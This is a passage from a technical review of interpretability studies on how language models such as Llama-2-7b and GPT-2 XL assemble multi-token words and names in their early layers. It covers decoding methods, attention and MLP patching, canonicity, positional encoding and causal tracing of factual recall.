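A failure to decode a word can come from the decoder. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that an ideal decoder could in principle recover almost every word. The 22.6% in Llama-2-7b are words that one particular prompt failed to decode at any layer.

The result can depend on the decoder. *Superscopes* (2025) amplifies vectors before patching them in and can then interpret MLP outputs, where ordinary Patchscopes rarely succeeds. Amplification might also recover some of the missing words, but nobody appears to have tried this.

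Spelling is another obstacle. Kaplan and colleagues' criterion requires every token of the word, so a vector fails if it identifies the word's meaning but not its exact form. In Morand and colleagues' list of errors, for example, Phi-2 turned "Rangoon" into "Yangon", which is the same city, and "IGLS" into "GLIS", which has the right letters in the wrong order. Other errors lose the identity itself, such as "Roberto Mancini" becoming "Carlo Mazzone".

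Morand and colleagues then put the original text before the vector, so that the model could copy the name instead of spelling it from the vector alone. The share of names Phi-2 got right rose from 64% to 93%. To copy a name, the model still has to find where it starts and ends, and copying random three-token sequences succeeded at most 19% of the time. For many names, then, the model can use the last token's state to find the name in the text but can't write the name from that state alone.

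This division of labour is plausible because the model can use attention to retrieve the spelling from the text when needed, so the last token need not carry it. Lack of room doesn't explain the division, since Morand and colleagues could train a vector to hold almost any name of reasonable length.

The names that Phi-2 and Pythia decoded from the vector alone were mostly frequent in the Pile. Frequency mattered more than the number of tokens, although the two are correlated. This is evidence against token count as the main cause of failure and is closer to Kaplan and colleagues' explanation that some words are missing from the model's store. The low rate for Arabic fits both explanations, because Llama-2-7b has probably seen little Arabic and also splits Arabic words into many tokens.

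Averaging the states of all the tokens in a name worked better than using the last token's state alone. Even at layer 0, the average of the raw embeddings gave 51%, against 33% for the last token's embedding. This average contains every token but not their order, and Phi-2 decoded the average for "ITALY" as "YALIT". Last-token states from the middle layers gave up to 64%, so these layers do more than add the token embeddings together.

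A model's prior preferences can also override what a vector contains. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave four small models sentences such as "Here is a purple broccoli", took the hidden state at the noun, and asked in a second run whether the broccoli was green or purple. The models tended to answer "green". Across their tests, answers were on average 18.84% less faithful to the vector when the model had a strong prior preference. In word decoding, the same bias would favor a common word over a rare one that resembles it, which would raise the decoding rate for common words and lower it for rare ones.

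### Meaning without spelling

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* used a test that involves no guessing or spelling. It compared the similarity of two words' vectors with human ratings of how related the words are, for 6,607 word pairs and two models. It measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

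| Vectors compared | Pairs of multi-token words | Pairs of single-token words |
|---|---|---|
| From the embedding table | 0.15 and 0.06 | 0.63 and 0.62 |
| Hidden states at the last token, layers 5 to 6 | 0.59 and 0.51 | at most 0.06 higher |

The embeddings of the fragments are almost useless for predicting how related two multi-token words are. By layer 5 or 6, the hidden state at the last token predicts the relatedness ratings almost as well as embeddings do for single-token words. Predictions for single-token words barely improve over the same layers, so the early layers do not help every word this much. Layers 5 and 6 are also within the range where Patchscopes works best, layers 5 to 7.

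The resulting vectors depend on the order of the pieces. Cosine similarity to the normal vector was 0.21 when the researchers reversed a word's pieces and 0.27 when they shuffled them, compared with a ceiling of 0.96 for single-token words. A model that only mixed the fragments together at the last token would have produced vectors much more similar to the normal one. However, the ratings cannot show that each word has its own vector, since two close synonyms could share one and still get a high score.

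### Phrases in newer models

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, extended decoding to phrases and to larger models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.3-70B. Their prompts lead the model to an idea that the text never names. For example, one prompt asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity can trap light. To answer "event horizon", the model presumably has to represent "black hole" first.

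An ordinary lens can show only "black" because it ranks single tokens. Concept Lens has the model complete such first tokens into candidate phrases. It then places each candidate in a fixed prompt, followed by the unrelated sentence "The capital of France is Paris", and derives a vector for the candidate from the hidden states over that sentence. Finally, it ranks the candidates, together with all single tokens, by how well their vectors match the hidden state under study.

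On 2,400 such prompts, the intended phrase was among the top ten in 36.6% of cases with one underlying lens and 54.5% with another, averaged over five models. Template Lens, an earlier method that needs a list of phrases in advance, reached 21.7%. These figures also count a prompt as a success if the phrase ranked in the top ten at any one layer, but only within a range of middle layers that the researchers fixed beforehand.

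Much of the remaining failure occurred because the search for candidates missed the correct phrase. When the researchers added that phrase to the list, it reached the top ten in 80.2% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the model and lens, compared with 23.1% to 61.9% for the full method. The full method's rates therefore underestimate what the hidden states contain.

Gong, Huang and Wang also split 500 single-token words in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port". The vectors they derived from positions after the word identified the right word among the 500 in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, compared with at most 66.8% for vectors built directly from the fragments. This shows that information about the assembled word reaches those later positions. The rates are not comparable with Kaplan and colleagues' 80%, which was measured at a different position in the text and required the right word to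 rank first among all 32,000 tokens.

These readouts don't show whether the model uses what they decode. Patchscopes, for instance, inserts a vector from layer 5 at the model's input, where such a vector never appears in normal operation, so its success shows that the network can process the vector but not that layer 6 normally does so. For this reason, Kaplan and colleagues also ablated the MLP outputs that seemed to carry the word. Gong, Huang and Wang replaced one phrase's vector with another's inside the model, and its answers shifted toward those that fit the new phrase. They tested ideas that a model infers in its middle layers, so their result is only indirect evidence about words it has just read in its early layers.

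## Interventions that show how attention and MLPs assemble a word

Decoding a word from a hidden state does not show which parts of the model put it there. Kaplan and colleagues studied this in Llama-2-7b by measuring attention, reading the MLP outputs and then removing some of those outputs.

### Attention to earlier pieces

They collected 5,571 two-token words from Wikipedia text and measured how much the second token attends to the first in each layer. Tokens often attend to the one just before them, so the baseline was how much single-token words attend to the previous token, which belongs to another word.

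In layers 1 and 2, counting from 0, the second token of a two-token word attended far more to the first than a single-token word attended to the token before it. From layer 3 to layer 17 the reverse was true, and attention to the first token fell by up to about 90%. Three- and four-token words showed the same pattern. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the pieces in the first few layers and then makes little use of their original positions.

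In six of the later layers, attention to the first half is again above the baseline, without a clear pattern. Attention weights also show only which tokens a head attends to, not what it copies from them or whether any later layer uses the copy.

### The word in the MLP outputs

To see where the word first appears, Kaplan and colleagues returned to their misspelled words and applied the embedding readout to each MLP's output instead of the hidden state. The correctly spelled word appeared in the MLP outputs a few layers before it appeared in the hidden state. At least one MLP output matched the word in 70% of cases, compared with 66% for the hidden state. (The paper's introduction gives 85% for the MLP outputs without saying which words it covers.)

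However, the layer-by-layer retrieval rate was lower overall for the MLP outputs than for the hidden state. This would be expected if MLPs write different words at different layers, because the hidden state keeps what earlier MLPs added.

Kaplan and colleagues then removed these outputs. They took single-token words ending in "ing", "ion" or "est" and split off the ending, so that "eating" became "eat" and "ing". For each word they found the MLP outputs at the last token that decoded to the whole word, which occurred in about 5% of layers, and set them to zero. The share of words they could read from the hidden state fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen MLP outputs had little or no effect.

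The drop is less informative than it looks, because the same readout selected the outputs and scored the result. Leaving out normalization, the score of a word with embedding $e_w$ at layer $\ell$ is a sum of contributions:

$$e_w \cdot x^{(\ell)} = e_w \cdot x^{(0)} + \sum_{k \le \ell} e_w \cdot \text{attention}^{(k)} + \sum_{k \le \ell} e_w \cdot \text{MLP}^{(k)}$$

The selected MLP outputs are the ones that point most clearly toward $e_w$. Suppose "eating" scores 10 and "eats" scores 8, and one MLP output adds 6 points to "eating" and 2 to "eats". Without that output, the scores are 4 and 6, so the readout returns "eats" even if no later layer used the output. Random outputs rarely point toward the word, so the control does not rule out this possibility.

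A second test is more independent because it scores the model's answers. Kaplan and colleagues split single-token country names in two and asked the model for the capital:

| Condition | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| Country name as one token | 95% |
| Name split in two | 88% |
| Split, random MLP outputs removed | 74% |
| Split, outputs that decode to the country removed | 41% |

Removing the selected outputs lowered the score by 47 points, compared with 14 for random ones, so the model relies on them to answer. But the control matches only the number of outputs. If the selected ones are mostly in the early layers, or are larger than average, removing them might do more damage whatever they encode. Removing outputs of similar size from neighbouring layers would be a more convincing control.

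### Canonicity

Busigin and Pinter avoid deletion in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They swap activations between runs on two words that differ in only one token. Their method needs a measure of how well the model has put a split word back together, which they call canonicity. It is the cosine similarity between two hidden states, one at the last token of the split word and one for the same word given as a single token:

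$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\!\left(h_{\text{split}}^{(n-2)},\; h_{\text{single}}^{(n-2)}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of layers, so in Llama-2-7b they compare the states after layer 30, the second-to-last. In all twelve models they tested, similarity at about this depth best predicted whether the two inputs lead to the same next-token predictions. For the 20% of split words with the highest canonicity (0.97 on average), the model's most likely next token matched the unsplit word's 78% of the time. For the 20% with the lowest canonicity (0.65 on average), it matched only 24% of the time.

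Two ways of splitting the same word can give very different results:

| Word | Split with high canonicity | Split with low canonicity |
|---|---|---|
| shown | sh, own: 0.96 | show, n: 0.29 |
| median | med, ian: 0.92 | media, n: 0.26 |
| gender | g, ender: 0.98 | ge, nder: 0.36 |
| cried | c, ried: 0.92 | cr, ied: 0.29 |

Busigin and Pinter picked these words from those with the largest differences. Splitting "shown" into "show" plus "n" keeps a meaningful part intact and is the better split grammatically, but it does much worse. After "show" and "n", the model's most likely next token is "ights", which would make "nights", so it has treated the final "n" as the start of a new word.

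### Swapping one half of a word

In their main experiment, Busigin and Pinter paired a successful split with a failed one. In one kind of pair, both words end in the same token, such as _po, or (successful) and _err, or (failed). The last position starts with the same embedding in both runs, so any difference that appears there must arrive through attention.

They ran the model on both words, then replaced the output of layer 1's attention at "or" in the "error" run with the output from the "poor" run. They scored the result by its similarity to the single token "poor". Across all such pairs, the failed split had an average similarity of 0.44, the successful one 0.91 and the patched run 0.69. The patch therefore closed this share of the gap:

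$$\frac{0.69 - 0.44}{0.91 - 0.44} \approx 53\%$$

In the other kind of pair, the words begin the same way but end differently, as "poor" and "poem" would if split after "po". For these pairs, the same attention patch closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the output of layer 1's MLP closed 52%.

| Patch in layer 1 | Failed split | Patched from an unrelated word | Patched from the paired word | Successful split |
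|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, pairs with the same ending | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| MLP, pairs with the same beginning | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

The attention patch has almost no effect on pairs with the same beginning because the last position reads from the same first token in both runs. The attention weights could still have differed, since they also depend on the last token, but Busigin and Pinter measured a cosine similarity of 0.948 between the two attention outputs.

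Three heads in layer 1 carry most of this signal, and one of them, head 27, closes 17% of the gap alone. Its output at the last position is nearly identical for two words with the same first token (0.998) and very different for words with different first tokens (0.144), so it depends almost entirely on the first token.

These results support a two-stage mechanism in which attention brings in a signal that identifies the first piece and the MLP combines it with the last piece. The evidence for the MLP stage is less direct, because word pairs with the same beginning have different last tokens. The patched MLP output therefore also includes anything the MLP produces for "or" regardless of the first token. The patch from an unrelated word does not rule out this contribution, because that word also has a different ending.

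The patches also changed the model's predictions. With the attention patch, the most likely next token matched the one after "poor" in 27.6% of cases, up from 3.5%, compared with 60.4% for an intact successful split. The patch makes the run on "error" behave more like a run on "poor", but it does not repair "error". The experiment therefore shows how information about the first piece reaches the last position, but not why some splits fail.

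Layer 1 also attends to the previous token in ordinary text, so the effect might not be specific to split words. To test this, Busigin and Pinter built 1,000 sequences of two ordinary words, paired so that only the first word differed, as in "the cat" and "a cat". Two words have no single-token form for comparison, so they measured similarity to the hidden state of the run that supplied the patch. The attention patch closed 6.2% of the gap for ordinary word pairs and 50.8% for split words. The difference is large, but an article may matter less to the representation of "cat" than "po" does to that of "poor".

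### Longer words

Words split into more tokens take more layers to assemble. Busigin and Pinter patched the whole hidden state at the last position, one layer at a time, and recorded the first layer where this closed 80% of the gap. In Llama-2-7b, that was layer 2 for two-token words, layer 5 for three-token words and layer 6 for six-token words. The third token adds about three layers, and each further token adds less than one.

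A token's distance from the end of the word matters as well as the number of tokens. When two three-token words differed only in the middle token, 80% of the gap was closed by layer 3, compared with layer 5 when they differed in the first token.

The intermediate tokens also help pass information along. "Anticipation" can be split into _ant, ic, ipa, tion and "participation" into _part, ic, ipa, tion, so the two differ only in the first token. If the hidden state at "ic" differs between the two runs, attention must have brought it information about the first token. Busigin and Pinter copied the hidden states at these intermediate positions from the failed run into the successful one and measured how much canonicity fell at the last token.

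In five-token words, each intermediate position mattered for only two or three layers, and this window shifted about one layer later with each successive position. This is what we would expect if each position passed information about the first token to later ones. Corrupting all the intermediate positions at once lowered canonicity by at most 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. A 21% drop is sizeable because a hidden state for the wrong word still scores about half as high as one for the right word. In the two-token pairs with the same ending, the failed split scored 0.44 and the successful one 0.91.

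For five-token words, corrupting the positions together caused a drop 1.6 times the sum of the drops from corrupting them one at a time. The positions can therefore partly compensate for one another, so measuring the drops individually underestimates their combined effect.

### Positional encoding

Busigin and Pinter repeated the tests on twelve models from eight families and found both stages in all of them. The number of layers the stages take varies widely across models, and the only design feature that correlates with this number is how the model represents token order.

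An attention head sets its weights by comparing a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each position it can read. This comparison does not depend on distance unless the model encodes position. Older models add a learned vector for each absolute position to the token embeddings. Rotary encoding, which most newer models use, rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so the comparison depends on how far apart two tokens are. ALiBi lowers the attention score as distance increases.

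The table gives the layer by which 80% of the gap was closed.

| Model | Positional encoding | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Rotary | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama-2-7b | Rotary | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Rotary | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Pythia 410M, 1B and 6.9B | Rotary | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | ALiBi | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Learned absolute | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| OPT 1.3B | Learned absolute | 7 | 10 | 11 |
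| OPT 6.7B | Learned absolute | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-2 Large | Learned absolute | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned absolute | 7 | 14 | 17 |

Busigin and Pinter summarize this as one to five layers for models with rotary position embeddings and five to ten for models with learned absolute position embeddings. BLOOM falls between the two groups for two-token words, but for four-token words it takes as many layers as GPT-2 XL, the slowest model.

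Model size, tokenizer and training data do not explain the split. GPT-J and GPT-Neo both use GPT-2's tokenizer and were trained on the Pile, yet GPT-J needs one layer for a two-token word and GPT-Neo needs five. But these twelve existing models differ in many ways at once, so training two models that differ only in their positional encoding would be a cleaner test.

The proposed explanation is that a head with relative positions can pick out the previous token in one step, while a model with absolute positions must first compute which token that is. Busigin and Pinter did not test this. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, support the part about rotary models.

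They proved that rotary encoding allows a head to put nearly all its attention on the previous token, whatever that token is. The idea is easiest to see in two dimensions. Suppose every token has the same key, and the query is that key turned back by one step of the rotation. If each step turns a vector by the angle $g$, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is proportional to

$$\cos\big((j - i + 1)\,g\big)$$

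This equals 1 at the previous token, where $j = i-1$. With the fastest rotation, one radian per token, the current token and the one two places back both score 0.54. If the head multiplies its scores by 10, the softmax gives the previous token about 100 times the weight of either one. One rotation speed is not enough, because a token seven places back scores 0.96, nearly as high as the previous token. Heads can combine several speeds to distinguish such positions.

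A head in Gemma 7B's first layer works in much this way. Another of the model's heads attends to the previous token only if that token is an apostrophe. In "I'm", it links "m" to the apostrophe, the sort of connection needed to join a word's pieces.

Barbero and colleagues also proved that a head without any positional encoding cannot learn to attend only to the previous token. The proof does not cover models with learned absolute positions, because they receive position information. Why those models take longer to assemble words remains unexplained.

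### Predicting success from early layers

If the early layers determine whether a word is assembled, their hidden states should show whether it will succeed. Busigin and Pinter ranked split words by canonicity and kept the top and bottom fifths. In the layer where 80% of the gap is closed, they took the average hidden state of each group and used the direction from one average to the other as a probe:

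$$\hat d = \frac{\mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}} \rVert}$$

A word's score is how far its hidden state extends along $\hat d$. In layer 2 of Llama-2-7b, the probe's AUROC was 0.94 for words on their own and 0.97 for words within sentences. With shuffled labels, it fell to chance, about 0.5. A probe fitted to words on their own also worked on different words within sentences, with an AUROC of 0.91. Across all twelve models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for words on their own and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words within sentences.

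Such a probe could detect, before a model writes an answer, that it has misread a word. But leaving out the middle 60% of words makes the task easier than it would be in practice. The probe may also rely on something simpler than assembly. Successful and failed splits can end differently, and a final "n" or "r" might be enough to predict failure. Busigin and Pinter made sure that splits of the same word didn't appear in both the training and test data, but different words with the same last token still could.

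### Retrieval or composition?

Researchers disagree about what the MLP does when it combines the pieces. Kaplan and colleagues describe this step as retrieval from an inner lexicon stored in the MLPs. Busigin and Pinter argue for continuous composition, in which the MLP computes a representation from the pieces instead of looking up a finished one. As evidence, they showed that canonicity changed smoothly when they scaled the MLP's output up and down, without the sudden jump one might expect from a lookup.

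This experiment cannot distinguish the two accounts, because it changes the MLP's output after the MLP has already produced it. Let $m$ be that output, $a$ the rest of the hidden state and $r$ the reference state for the single-token word. Scaling $m$ by a factor $c$ gives the similarity

$$\cos(r,\, a + c\,m) = \frac{r \cdot a + c\,(r \cdot m)}{\lVert r \rVert\,\lVert a + c\,m \rVert}$$

which changes smoothly with $c$ whether $m$ came from a lookup table or from a calculation. The actual measurement comes many layers later, so a jump could only have come from those later layers. The smooth response is therefore evidence against a later step that snaps an approximate word to a stored one, but says nothing about how the MLP produced $m$.

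Varying the MLP's input would be a better test, for instance by gradually weakening the signal that attention brings from the first piece. Even then, a smooth response would not rule out retrieval. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, gave the standard account of MLPs as memory. Each neuron has a key $k_i$, the pattern it responds to, and a value $v_i$, the vector it adds to the stream:

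$$y = \sum_i \text{ReLU}(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i + b$$

Although this kind of memory stores particular combinations, a neuron's contribution increases gradually with how well the input matches its key. For example, the two-token detector $\text{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$ from the discussion of phrase neurons has an activation of 0.2 when the signal for the first piece is 0.2 and the signal for the second is at its full strength of 1.

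An MLP layer also combines many entries to produce its output. In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues studied, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the token that the layer's output promoted most differed from every individual neuron's top token. Kaplan and colleagues similarly describe their lexicon as "soft", meaning that several vectors combine to form a word and the model may retrieve it at more than one layer. Because this kind of retrieval combines many vectors and can span layers, it is hard to tell apart from continuous composition by looking at how gradually the output changes.

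*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually changed the hidden state after the first layer from one prompt's to another's. The model's output barely changed over long stretches, then changed abruptly at a boundary. These boundaries became sharper with training and model size. But a path between two prompts usually crosses only one boundary, while hundreds or thousands of neurons switch on or off, so a jump in the output does not necessarily mean that the model has moved from one stored entry to another.

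A more useful test is whether a general rule can predict a word's representation from its parts. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, tested the simplest rule, addition. They took 3,432 English words that have their own token in six models and can also be split into two tokens, such as "limit" into "li" and "mit". They ran the whole word and each piece separately through each model, then added the vectors of the two pieces.

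The sums need not lie in the same part of the space as the word vectors, so the researchers fitted a rotation on 2,745 of the words. With the sums as the columns of $X$ and the whole-word vectors as the columns of $Y$, they chose the orthogonal matrix that brings the two closest together:

$$W^* = \arg\min_{W^\top W = I} \lVert W X - Y \rVert_F$$

For the other 687 words, they checked whether the closest whole-word vector to the rotated sum was the right one.

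Addition worked well even in the later layers of Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse, a multilingual model. In Falcon and Qwen2.5 it worked until the later layers. In Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 it worked only moderately at the embedding layer and stopped working almost immediately after that. Peng and colleagues suggest that the Llama models either combine pieces nonlinearly or memorize the results. In every model, addition was less successful for words with no smaller meaningful parts, such as "limit", than for words like "hotpot". This would make sense if models have to learn the meaning of words like "limit" separately.

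When the researchers ran both pieces through the model together, addition also worked well in the middle layers of the Llama models. This is weaker evidence for a simple rule, because by then the second piece's hidden state may already represent the whole word, in which case the sum would match the word because it includes that state.

When "gender" is split into "g" and "ender", Llama-2-7b's hidden state is almost the same as for the unsplit word. The model would ordinarily never have seen this non-canonical split, which is a reason to doubt that it memorizes exact token sequences. A general spelling rule would explain the result, but it should also work for "ge" and "nder", where canonicity is only 0.36. The model may have learned some combinations from other words that contain the same pieces, or it may recognize familiar words from incomplete evidence. Testing invented words, which have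 no stored entry to retrieve, would help separate these explanations.

Most of the causal evidence concerns words that have their own token. Busigin and Pinter need the single-token version to calculate canonicity, and Kaplan and colleagues also split single-token words for their ablations. The words a model must assemble in normal use, such as rare words, technical terms and most names, have no such version. Kaplan and colleagues' measurements show that attention gathers the pieces of these words in early layers too, but neither set of interventions tests what the MLPs then do with them. A model may also understand a split word through a representation quite unlike that of its single token, and canonicity would then count a success as a failure.

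## Multi-token names in experiments on factual recall

Unlike an artificially split word, a name such as "The Space Needle" has no single-token version to compare it with. Its parts are ordinary words that don't together describe an observation tower in Seattle. The vector at "Needle" has to identify that tower and let the model recall facts about it. Most studies of such vectors have a model finish a sentence like "The Space Needle is in downtown" and look for the parts of the network that the answer depends on.

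### Restoring one state at a time

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of activation patching called causal tracing. They ran 1,000 factual statements through GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, three times each:

1. In the clean run, they stored every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of all the name's tokens, which usually made the model lose the answer.
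3. In the restored run, they kept the noise but put back one stored hidden state, at one position and layer.

The indirect effect of a state is the probability of the correct answer that it brings back:

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the state at the last token of the name, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

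Attention may still be important for joining the name despite its low figure, because its restored output reaches a position where the other half of the name is still missing. The same was true of the attention head in the "Nobel Peace" circuit.

Meng and colleagues then restored states while holding the later MLPs at that position to their outputs from the corrupted run. States from the lowest layers lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of it. An early state at "Needle" therefore helps because the middle-layer MLPs process it, and a later state already contains what they add. They concluded that these MLPs take in a representation of the name and return stored facts about it.

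To test this, they changed the weights of one middle-layer MLP so that its typical input at the end of "Space Needle" would produce a vector that leads the model to answer "Paris". Such edits succeeded for 99.8% of 10,000 test facts, but ordinary further training of one layer succeeded for 99.6%. Hase and colleagues later showed that editing a layer can change a fact even when such methods locate the fact in a different layer. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the model stored the fact.

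### Enriching the name with facts

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed the name's vector through GPT-2 XL and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple".

They first blocked the last position of the prompt from attending to the name, in several neighbouring layers at a time. Doing this in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%, so the prediction depends on information that leaves the name's tokens fairly late.

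Geva, Bastings and colleagues examined what the name's vector contains by applying the logit lens to the state at its last token and taking the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, these included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The attributes rate is the share of the 50 that also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after removing common words. It rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The average of the name's token embeddings scored only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J, so most of these associations come from later processing, which the researchers call subject enrichment.

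They then set either the MLP outputs or the attention outputs at the name's last token to zero for ten consecutive layers. Removing the early MLP outputs lowered the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL by about 88%, while removing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. Early MLPs matter much more for enrichment, but the experiment does not separate recognizing "Beats Music" from recalling facts about it, because a model without ten layers of MLPs may fail at both.

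The attributes rate also has limits. The researchers acknowledge that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers, and a token can count as an attribute because it often occurs near the name, even if the model stores no fact connecting them.

When an attention head retrieved the answer, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average among the tokens read from the name's enriched vector, so later heads have to pick out the relevant fact. Replacing the name's states with earlier, less enriched ones reduced how often they did so by up to half. Models also use other routes to an answer. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up to the correct answer.

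### Combining the tokens of an athlete's name

In *Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts on Pythia 2.8B, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to separate how the model combines tokens from how it looks up facts. The model had to name the sport of 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players. Most parts of these names belong to many people, so the model usually needs the full name, such as "Tim Duncan", to identify the sport. The team kept only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%, which may have let in some lucky guesses.

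They worked backwards from the answer and found that one attention head in layer 16 reads the sport from the last token of the name. They combined this head's weights with the output vectors for the three sports to make a linear classifier without any training. When they applied it to earlier layers, its accuracy reached about 90% by layer 6.

They then removed parts of the prompt and the model to see which were needed. Removing the text before the name made little difference, so the model looks up the sport whether or not the prompt asks for it. Replacing attention outputs with their averages from layer 2 onwards also did little harm, but doing so in layer 0 or layer 1 ruined performance.

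| What remains of the model | Accuracy, read after layer 6 | Accuracy, read after layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Name only, no attention from layer 2 | 85% | 94% |
| The same, without the MLP in layer 1 | 81% | 90% |

Google DeepMind's team concluded that layers 0 and 1 bring the name's tokens together, and that the MLPs in layers 2 to 6 do most of the lookup. For names of two tokens they could reduce the first step to a sum:

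$$x = E_{\text{first}}(t_1) + E_{\text{last}}(t_2) + b$$

Here $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the two tokens and $b$ is a constant. $E_{\text{last}}$ adds the token's embedding to the output of the first MLP, which in Pythia depends only on the current token. $E_{\text{first}}$ passes the first name through the attention heads that copy it. The two functions write to different parts of the space, so the model can distinguish "Duncan" as a first name from "Duncan" as a surname.

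The sum contains both tokens but predicts the sport no better than the tokens do separately, so at this stage the model has combined the name's tokens but not yet linked them to the person. The two steps aren't perfectly separate, since the embeddings of some surnames already indicate a sport. The separation also holds only for the athletes' sports, and the reduction to a sum holds only for two-token names.

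### Why the lookup could not be explained neuron by neuron

In the third post, the team at Google DeepMind tried to work out how the five MLPs turn this sum into a sport. The simplest proposal was that single neurons do it in one step. A neuron might fire on "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" and promote everything the model knows about both. It would also fire on "Tim Jordan", but the errors would mostly cancel out if each athlete had several neurons, as "social security" does.

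If neurons worked this way, the five MLPs could run side by side, but cutting the connections between them hurt performance, especially cutting those that leave layer 2. The same neurons would also matter for every fact about a person. The team tested this by ablating neurons one at a time on nine facts that the model knows about Michael Jordan. A neuron's importance for one fact was nearly unrelated to its importance for another, except between two facts that were both years.

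A further test measured how much a neuron responds to the combination beyond what its parts explain. With $a$ as the average activation for each kind of name, the non-linear excess is

$$a(\text{Michael Jordan}) - a(\text{Michael, other surname}) - a(\text{other first name, Jordan}) + a(\text{neither})$$

A neuron that only adds the two signals has an excess of $2 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 0$, while one that requires both has an excess of $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$. Neurons that created an excess and passed it directly to the layer-16 head accounted for a median of about 23% of the total excess that reached the head. The rest depended on intermediate results from earlier MLPs.

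The team's other proposal was "hash and lookup". Early MLPs would scramble each name into a vector unlike that of any other name, even one that shares a token, and later MLPs would match the scrambled vectors to sports. If the early layers only scrambled, a probe for the sport should score about 33% there, which is chance. But probes already scored about 50% on the summed tokens and then improved fairly smoothly, with a larger rise between layers 4 and 5. Known names also produced larger MLP outputs than unknown combinations of the same first names and surnames, which pure scrambling would not explain.

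The researchers still found some evidence of scrambling. If an MLP were linear, the midpoint of its outputs for "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" would equal the midpoint for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". In most of the MLPs, the distance between these midpoints was 60% to 70% of the distance for unrelated names. When the weights were randomly shuffled, it was 20% to 40%, so training had made the MLPs better at breaking up the sum.

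The researchers found one neuron in layer 5 that fires more on baseball players. Replacing its activation with the average raised the loss on those players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also fires on unrelated text, such as "External" in "External Links", and part of its effect is to strengthen a signal that earlier layers have already produced.

They considered the attempt to reverse-engineer the lookup mostly a failure. There may be little structure to find, because knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball does not help anyone work out that George Brett plays baseball. A network has to memorize each athlete's sport, and nothing in training pushes it to spread these facts over neurons in a way that people can interpret. The data were also limited, with 1,500 names for about 50,000 neurons.

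### A description that sharpens layer by layer

The sport is a single attribute, so it cannot show which entity a vector represents when the name is only partly resolved. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore decoded whole descriptions, as they did for "Alexander the Great". For "Diana, Princess of Wales", Vicuna 13B, a chat model built on Meta's LLaMA, produced these:

| Layer | Description | What it seems to refer to |
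|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom | Wales |
| 3 | A country in Europe | Wales |
| 4 | A title of queens | Princess of Wales, as a title |
| 5 | A title of the Prince of Wales's wife | Princess of Wales, as a title |
| 6 | Diana, with her dates and first husband | Diana |

The description gradually includes earlier words. Unlike the fragments of a split word, the parts of this name form meaningful shorter names, so the early descriptions make sense but refer to the wrong thing.

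Ghandeharioun and colleagues repeated the test with the 200 most popular and 200 least popular entities in a question-answering dataset, and scored the descriptions by their overlap with Wikipedia's. Scores rose over the first five layers and then slowly declined, possibly because the placeholder in the second prompt interferes when they insert the vector at a later layer. Rare entities scored much lower than popular ones. A low score can mean that the model did not resolve the name, or that it did but knew little about the entity.

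They also inserted the hidden state of a name's last token into a prompt asking for one fact about the named entity. Averaged over layers, GPT-J gave the right chief executive for 47.8% of companies, compared with 5.0% for a trained probe. GPT-J may have recalled the executive only while processing the prompt that received the state, so the state itself need not contain that fact.

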